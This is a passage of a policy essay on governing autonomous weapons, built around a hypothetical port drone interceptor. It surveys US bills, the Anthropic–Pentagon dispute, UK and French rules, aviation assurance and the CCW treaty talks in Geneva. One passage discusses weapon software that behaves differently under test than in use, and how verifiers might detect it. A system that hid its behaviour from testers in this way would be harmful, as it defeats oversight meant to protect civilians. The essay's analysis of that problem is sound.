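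The most important part of the bill for the port is its exemption for any operator-supervised weapon that engages materiel targets to intercept a fast or massed attack, whether or not the place it defends has people in it. The directive's matching exemption covers only the defense of installations and vehicles with people in them. Because the bill's test criteria cover only weapons subject to its general policy, and exempt weapons are not, the interceptor would not be subject to the bill's testing rules or its reviews. Section 3 of the directive would still cover it, but only as long as the Department keeps that section in its rewrite.

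The committee's text would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful to record because they happen more often than accidents. Suppose the interceptor hits a helicopter on one flight in 10,000 but comes within 10 m of the corridor on one flight in 200. The port would need about 30,000 flights for a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one collision, but only 600 for the same chance of recording a near miss. Staff on one programme could also learn from a shared repository about a fault that another programme had found in the same classifier.

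In civil aviation, NASA has collected such reports from American pilots and controllers since 1976 through a confidential system. Its designers kept it separate from the regulator so that people would have less reason to hide mistakes. A military repository would need similar protection for those who report, and probably secrecy as well, since an enemy could use a list of near misses to work out what to try.

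Neither version is law. Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July and that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran. The Senate bill stalled. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 17 November, says that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and that both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, so similar rules could return next year even if these fail.

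### Anthropic's argument about reliability

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered AI companies to let the Pentagon use their models for "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance inside the United States. Liang calls the Pentagon's response in February and March coercive and unprecedented. It included naming the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of military work. Anthropic challenged this in court and by October had asked for a rehearing by the full federal appeals court in Washington, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

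Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's case in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. He also argued that without proper oversight these weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained soldiers, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability.

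Earlier the same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had written that the Department had no interest in using AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it was asking only to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions.

Amodei's main claim was about whether the technology works well enough, and Parnell's was about who should decide. The Pentagon could be right that elected governments, not suppliers, should set military policy, and Anthropic could still be right about its product. "Any lawful use" doesn't settle whether the technology is reliable enough, because a lawful weapon can still fail more often than its users should accept.

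A maker's warning deserves weight, especially when the maker loses business by giving it, but this one was about large language models. Those models take in almost any text or image and have far too many coefficients for current verifiers to prove much about them. The interceptor's steering network might have five inputs and 13,000 coefficients, like the networks in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, and engineers can prove useful properties of a network that size. A language model that took one second to answer would also be too slow to steer the interceptor, which flies 40 m in that time.

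The claim matters more for the choice of targets. If a developer used a language model to judge from camera images and radio reports whether an aircraft was hostile, the model's mistakes would become the weapon's mistakes. An ordinary classifier has part of the same problem, because nobody can list all the images it might receive. Amodei's point about oversight applies to any autonomous weapon, whatever its software.

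The administration later made it harder for suppliers to keep restrictions on government use. Crowell & Moring reads the June memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that want such limits, while MeriTalk reports that agencies "may" do so if a company repeatedly violates the policy. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must also stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval. This makes sense because a sudden shutdown during a raid would be dangerous. But if the interceptor's maker discovered that its newest classifier mistook a common helicopter for an attack drone, it would have to persuade the government to withdraw the software. The contract should name someone who can decide within hours whether to withdraw it.

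### British and French rules

The British Ministry of Defence published its main AI rules in November 2024 as *JSP 936*, a directive on dependable AI that covers all military uses, from office software to weapons. Each large part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess the risks, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people, up to ministers. The ministry also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as precise as the American one.

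The British scheme starts from risk, while the American one starts from intended use. The port interceptor would therefore probably still go through the British process despite its defensive purpose, because it could kill a helicopter's crew.

British military safety rules also require a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. For the interceptor, one part might run as follows:

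1. The claim is that the interceptor stays out of the helicopter corridor.
2. The argument is that a separate monitor brakes in time, whatever the learned controller commands.
3. The evidence is a proof of the monitor, measurements of braking and tests of position error.

The argument fails if an enemy's false satellite signals produce a larger position error than the tests did. Setting it out this way makes that weakness obvious, so the approver knows to ask about it next.

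A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for a long time. A learned weapon has no such record, but a team under pressure to field it could similarly assume it was safe because it had succeeded in many simulations.

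In 2021, the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised the country to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as weapons that could change their own rules of operation and act without any human assessment of the situation. It accepted "partially autonomous" weapons if people set their missions and limits. The interceptor is autonomous by the American definition, but it would probably count as partially autonomous in France because its software is fixed and it operates in a defined area. Governments that publicly disagree about autonomous weapons can therefore still approve the same interceptor.

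### What civil aviation offers

Civil regulators have worked on machine learning in aircraft for several years. Under their usual software standard, DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. Developers can't do this for a neural network, because no single coefficient corresponds to a requirement such as "avoid helicopters".

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a substitute called learning assurance, which it developed in guidance published in March 2024. The developer defines the network's operational design domain, the conditions in which it will work. She then shows that the training data cover those conditions, tests the network on data not used in training, and checks that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one she trained. For the port, the domain would list winds, visibility,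 heights and types of aircraft, so she could easily see that the data contained no helicopters in fog.

Civil aviation guidance has two limits when applied to weapons. First, EASA's guidance left reinforcement learning, the method most likely to have trained the interceptor's steering, for later work. A joint American and European committee that began writing an industry standard in 2019 also concentrated first on networks that learn from labelled examples. Second, civil regulators expect aircraft to stay inside the stated conditions, but an enemy has good reason to push the interceptor outside them.

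Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required developers to get human approval for AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This requirement offers little help with a neural network's weights.

In civil aviation, a failure that would cause a catastrophe on a large airliner must be less likely than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Flight testing can't show this because, by the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts and from backups that can take over. They don't assign a failure rate to the software, and rely on a stricter development process where a fault would do more harm.

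Apparently no public standard, civil or military, sets a pass mark for a learned weapon controller. MIL-STD-882E ranks risks but lets a sufficiently senior official accept a high one. ASTM F3269, the standard for monitors that override unproved software, leaves the acceptable rate of false alarms to each project. The U.S. Senate bill comes closest by requiring a comparison. It would exempt a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the Secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objected within 30 days. An approver could test that claim, but a weapon could meet the comparison and still be dangerous if the supervised alternatives were themselves dangerous.

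### Flexible policy or binding thresholds

Supporters of flexible policy argue that weapons and threats differ too much for a single limit on mistaken attacks. A limit of one per 10,000 helicopter tracks would allow a mistake about every three years at a port with ten such tracks a day, but every 50 days at one with 200. The same limit could be too loose for a city and too strict for a ship in an empty sea. Threats can also change faster than rules, and combat results reveal faults that tests miss. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the Pentagon's project to set up the new command, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand.

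A fixed test can also mislead, because developers who know the pass mark can train the software for the test conditions, and a weapon that passes may do worse in conditions the test left out. Showing a very low failure rate takes tens of thousands of trials, so a strict limit could delay a useful interceptor for years while drones keep hitting the port.

The main argument for binding thresholds is that officials under pressure may adjust their standards to fit the results. Suppose the interceptor enters the corridor twice in 300 test flights, so the true rate could be as high as 2.1 per cent. An official who had set a limit of 1 per cent would have to refuse approval or explain in writing why she was changing the limit. Without a limit, she could call 2.1 per cent acceptable, and nobody could show that she would have said otherwise a month earlier. Combat data can't replace such a limit,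 because they are collected after fielding and usually record hits on the enemy rather than harm to others.

The objections to a single numerical limit are sound, but they don't justify having no limits. A law could require each programme to set its own limits before testing begins, with a separate figure for each serious hazard and the conditions in which it applies. An independent office would approve the limits, keep some of the tests secret from the developers, and tell Congress whenever an official relaxed a limit. In an emergency, the port could still use an interceptor that had failed to meet a limit, but the commander would know which one and could, for example, keep helicopters on the ground while the interceptor was flying.

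## The dispute over international rules

Each government can set its own limits on autonomous weapons and relax them when it chooses. A treaty could hold many governments to the same limits. States have discussed new rules in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, but they didn't agree on whether it will be binding.

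### From the first talks to the Review Conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2016 they created a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, and in 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. In 2023 the group concluded that states should limit the types of targets these weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

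Later that year the parties gave the group until 2026 to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down", but adds that a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules.

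The number of supporters depends on the question:

- 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument, through a 2026 resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.
- 130 states had expressed support for a legally binding instrument by August 2026.
- 98 states supported one by the middle of the November conference.
- More than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft.

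Anews quotes the first figure from an ICRC statement. The figure isn't an official UN tally and doesn't show who voted against the resolution or abstained. The other counts come from two publications by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups: *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) and *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

UN General Assembly resolutions on weapons don't bind states. In its previous resolution, 80/57, the Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon they can't use in compliance with IHL. It also recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. A state could agree with both statements without wanting a treaty.

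The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

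### "Prohibited", "must" and "should"

The expert group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains five provisions that matter most for learned controllers. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) They differ in strength, and each would require different evidence from the port:

| Subject | Strength | Evidence for the port interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that users can't anticipate and limit | Use is "prohibited" | Error rates for each kind of aircraft, tests of falling wreckage |
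| Significant changes that the weapon makes to its own mission parameters, including by real-time learning | States "should" prevent them | Identical software before and after each flight |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | States "should" set them | Mission settings, and flight records that match them |
| Deactivation | States "should" ensure it | Measured abort times, including under jamming |
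| Testing, including realistic simulations | States "should" do it | Simulated results that agree with real flights |

Another clause adds that states "must" take all these measures into account when they design, develop and use the weapons. A state would therefore have to consider fitting an abort device but wouldn't have to fit one.

The prohibition depends on the circumstances of use, such as whether the port has closed its airspace, so the evidence has to come from conditions like those at the port.

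The clause on mission parameters has a gap. The interceptor's parameters would include its patrol area, its time limit and an instruction to target only attack drones. Engineers could store these parameters where the neural network can't alter them. But if the classifier kept learning in flight, it might start labelling helicopters as attack drones. The port could then show that no parameter had changed, even though the interceptor was now attacking helicopters. A stricter clause would forbid any change during a mission to the software that selects targets.

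The clause on limits is easy to check but contains no numbers. Two states would both have set a limit even if one confined its interceptors to within 3 km of the port for an hour and the other allowed them 500 km, an area about 28,000 times as large, for a month.

Under the draft, a weapon should have a timely way to be switched off "and/or" a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. Because of the "or", a weapon with no abort command would qualify if it had a timer that triggered such a mechanism. With a 30-minute timer, the interceptor could fly another 72 km after its operator decided to stop it.

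The testing clause has a useful purpose, which is to make sure people understand the weapon's capabilities and limits. A test report wouldn't achieve that if the port's commander never saw it. The draft also doesn't define "realistic", so a state could run thousands of simulations without including an enemy who adapts.

### What changed by September

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Delegates described the changes in speeches before and after the report's adoption. The UN's transcripts of these speeches are automatic and unofficial, so their general meaning is more reliable than their exact wording.

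The dispute over whether the rules should be binding also affected their content. The December draft said that states "shall refrain" from making or transferring weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, records In den Bosch explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty. Replacing it with "should" risked weakening duties that states already have, so he removed the clause.

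The group also added and then removed requirements for predictability. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a July draft that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In the following week's speeches, included in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil and Cuba complained that these terms had gone. Brazil said every earlier version had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December draft uses none of these words.

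The December draft asked states to ensure that the weapons' anticipated effects "are understood". In den Bosch said the final report instead requires that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "can be understood". He changed the wording because understanding is difficult to ensure. The new wording is weaker because it could be met if an engineer at the factory is able to understand the interceptor, even if nobody at the port does.

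The limit on changes to mission parameters was apparently dropped in the last hours. On the final afternoon, Türkiye was still explaining how it interpreted that paragraph. The following week, France's list of missing elements included limits on such changes, legal reviews of modified weapons, and technical details of testing. All three matter for software that developers retrain after approval.

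States disagree about how much of the prohibitions remains in the final report. Brazil said the report fell short of recognising the ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate or limit, while France said it contained clear prohibitions. Austria blamed a few delegations for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute.

The group did agree on which weapons the report covers. In den Bosch recorded that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose or primary function. The definition therefore probably covers a drone such as Anduril's Altius, even when an operator approves each target, if the drone can select and engage targets by itself.

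### Context-appropriate human judgement and control

The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law, but it doesn't define the phrase. At the port, judgement might mean deciding whether there is too much helicopter traffic to activate the interceptor, and control might mean setting its patrol area or aborting an attack. "Context-appropriate" means the amount of each can vary with the situation.

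A government could call any of three arrangements "context-appropriate". A supervisor could approve every target, or watch twelve interceptors at once and intervene only when something looked wrong. A commander could instead set the limits in the evening and sleep while the system operated.

Some flexibility is reasonable, and the phrase let states with very different policies keep talking. But if each state decides for itself what the context requires, other states will struggle to show that it has broken the rule.

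In March 2026 the United States rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The two phrases could lead to different results. A commander who honestly but wrongly believed that the interceptor could recognise helicopters would have acted in good faith, even if she had no way to stop it. Many delegations objected that the American wording was too weak to protect civilians.

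By September the United States was praising the group's paragraphs on control and human judgement. Türkiye accepted them but stated for the record, according to a United Nations transcript of the final day, that it understood them to create no new legal standard and not to require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

The specific measures the phrase covers therefore matter more than the phrase. An inspector can check whether the interceptor has a time limit, but can't measure whether control is appropriate. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that meaningful control depends partly on users' functional understanding of a weapon. Instructors could test that too, by showing the port's supervisors 20 simulated situations, asking what the interceptor will do in each, and comparing their answers with what it does.

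### The case for binding rules

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. It considered the July draft a good enough basis for negotiations but asked for two additions.

The first is a ban on weapons that use force when they detect a person. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of violations, because they could attack civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police or criminals might use them. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning about armed groups and criminal organisations, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

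The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. A tank normally remains a military objective, but a civilian bus can be one temporarily while it carries soldiers. Under this rule, the interceptor could still attack purpose-built attack drones. It probably couldn't attack a commercial drone that the enemy was using for scouting, because that drone would be a military objective only through its use.

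Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa were among the states that asked for a mandate to negotiate. Austria argued that without common rules, differing national interpretations could undermine international humanitarian law. Brazil wanted a new binding protocol, and Mexico said the group had already identified the issues and shouldn't start another round of discussion.

Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. It worries that the talks have focused on compliance with existing law and given too little attention to the broader importance of human control. The coalition largely supports the draft's provisions on testing and legal review but objects that they aren't legally binding. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the group to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the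 introduction to those provisions, so that the provisions could themselves become legal rules. Before the November conference, the coalition joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

Stop Killer Robots has also suggested a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. A majority is 65. Sixty-six parties had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, but some of them might not support this route. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them outside the CCW's framework, and it is unclear whether an Article 8 conference would satisfy it. Article 8 also requires a conference to adopt protocols in the same way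 as the original convention. States adopted that convention without a vote, so opponents could argue that consensus still applies. Any protocol adopted would bind only the states that joined it.

### Objections to the form and to the content

Russia objects to the content of the proposed rules as well as to making them binding. It says that IHL already applies fully and sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts human control as an important way to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide how to exercise it.

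Türkiye's clearest objection was that the group's work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor serve as the basis for one. It joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" refers only to obligations that each state already has. Türkiye isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the duty to review weapons, so on its reading a sentence with "must" may require less of Türkiye than of a party such as France. Türkiye also wanted weapons to still be allowed to act within parameters that a person had authorised, including for navigation and self-protection, and it rejected any duty to share source code or training data.

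The United States opposed a binding agreement in November, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, which Yeni Safak cites. In its September speech, the United States had asked for more work on how existing law applies and on when states should review modified weapons. It proposed a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Some of this work would also be useful for a treaty. For example, an agreed test for when retraining requires a new review would help reviewers whether or not the test was binding.

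Israel has taken a position similar to Russia's in past sessions, arguing that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons might help armed forces comply with it. It abstained in December 2023 when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons by 152 votes to 4. Israel's views on the individual clauses of the 2026 report are less clear from the public debate.

Singapore shares the aim of binding rules but raised the more practical objection that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing these weapons stayed out. This is a serious problem, because no treaty can bind Russia or the United States without their consent. But a treaty could still govern what its own parties buy and use. If the port's government joined, it would have to meet the treaty's testing rules even if it bought the interceptor from an American company.

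### Whether predictability can be a testable standard

In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations didn't think predictability and similar terms were agreed concepts in IHL or had a shared interpretation. A treaty could solve that by defining the terms. The July draft required weapons to be "adequately predictable and reliable", but a tester would need to know what counts as adequate.

One possible definition compares a developer's predictions with the results. Before each test, an independent tester chooses a situation $x$, and the developer predicts a range $I(x)$ for some measurement $y$. For the interceptor, $y$ could be its closest distance to the helicopter corridor. The standard might then be

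$$\Pr\big(y \in I(x)\big) \ge 0.95 \quad\text{with each range at most 20 m wide}$$

The limit on width is necessary because a developer who predicted "between 0 and 5 km" every time would always be right.

Suppose the tester runs 100 independent trials and requires at least 95 correct predictions. A developer who predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of passing, while one who predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time would almost always pass. This standard measures whether people know what the interceptor will do, which is close to what the draft clauses are meant to ensure.

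The standard has several weaknesses. An interceptor that always flew exactly 50 m into the corridor would be predictable but unsafe, so the treaty would need a separate safety requirement. A 5 per cent allowance would also be far too generous for target selection, where one wrong prediction could mean shooting down a helicopter. As with any test, the results would apply only to situations like those the tester chose. A 20 m margin might suit a small interceptor but be unsuitable for a torpedo.

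States could set a separate standard for each kind of weapon and draw on a shared list of test situations. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has already compiled realistic scenarios for legal discussion and used them in workshops during the September session. Engineers would have to turn these scenarios into detailed simulations and keep some secret from developers.

The British group Article 36, named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, proposed more specific rules in *Target profiles* (2020). They would govern a weapon's target profile, the set of conditions under which it will apply force. A treaty could, for instance, ban profiles that represent people or require users to understand each profile. This works well for a weapon that attacks any object above a certain size and speed, because an examiner can read its profile. For a learned classifier, the real profile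 is every sensor reading that the network would label as a target, and nobody can list them all. A ban on profiles that represent people would still be useful, since a developer who trains a network to recognise people knows that she is doing so.

Testers can therefore check whether a particular weapon produces the predicted results in stated conditions, but not whether software is predictable in general. A treaty could require states to record those conditions and predictions before they field a weapon. If the weapon later did something its government had said it wouldn't do, the government would have to explain why.

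### Checking secret software from outside

Traditional arms control depends largely on things that inspectors can see and count, such as missiles. Lueck (2019) points out in *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control* that learned software has no such physical features and that its operations are not transparent. Two interceptors could look identical even if only one waits for a person to approve each target. After the inspectors had left, a technician could turn this approval requirement on or off in minutes.

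The Geneva definition is based on capability, but it doesn't remove this difficulty. If it covers only what a drone can do with its present software, an inspector has to examine that software. If it also covers what a drone could do after an update, it includes a great many drones, because a small commercial computer seems to be enough for autonomous attacks.

Lueck suggests relying more on openness about military forces in general and on measures that build confidence between states. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges would be a step toward this, and India supported something similar. States could describe how they test weapons without revealing any software. But a government could leave out anything it wanted to hide, and nobody else could check.

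A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the interceptor's software, would provide firmer evidence. Changing a single coefficient produces a different code, and nobody can work out the software from the code. The port's government could send an international body the code for each new version within seconds, even if it updated the software often. If the interceptor later shot down a helicopter, the government could give investigators the software, and they could check that it matched the code. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed using such codes to protect records showing that a person had controlled each engagement.

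A matching code would show that the government had registered this software before the accident, but not that the interceptor was running it. The government could also refuse to hand anything over, and Türkiye has already rejected sharing source code. The method would mainly help a state that wanted to prove its own compliance.

Inspectors could instead test the weapon's behaviour without examining its software, for example by flying decoys past the interceptor and recording what it attacks. But software can behave differently during a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Wreckage and video from real attacks could similarly reveal that a weapon behaves differently in use than in tests. But as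 with the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, they might not show who or what had chosen the target.

Some limits are easier to check because they depend on hardware. An inspector could measure the interceptor's battery and warhead, which limit its range and the damage it can do, whatever software it runs. These measurements wouldn't show whether the interceptor can recognise a helicopter.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that rules can be useful without inspections. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no system for checking compliance, and the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines relies mainly on reports from its own members. Both probably helped to make these weapons less acceptable. But a laser built to blind people and a buried mine are easier to recognise than a forbidden software setting. A well-established ban can also lose members when they think they need the weapon.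 In 2025, five of Russia's neighbours announced that they were leaving the mine treaty because they felt threatened.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore have to depend mostly on states' own records and on investigations after something goes wrong. It could make this easier by requiring each weapon to record its sensor readings and target choices, and by giving an outside body the right to ask for them after civilian deaths. Getting states to accept such scrutiny would be difficult. Nakamitsu said that procedural disagreements had prevented the November conference from even reviewing how the parties were carrying out the CCW's existing rules.
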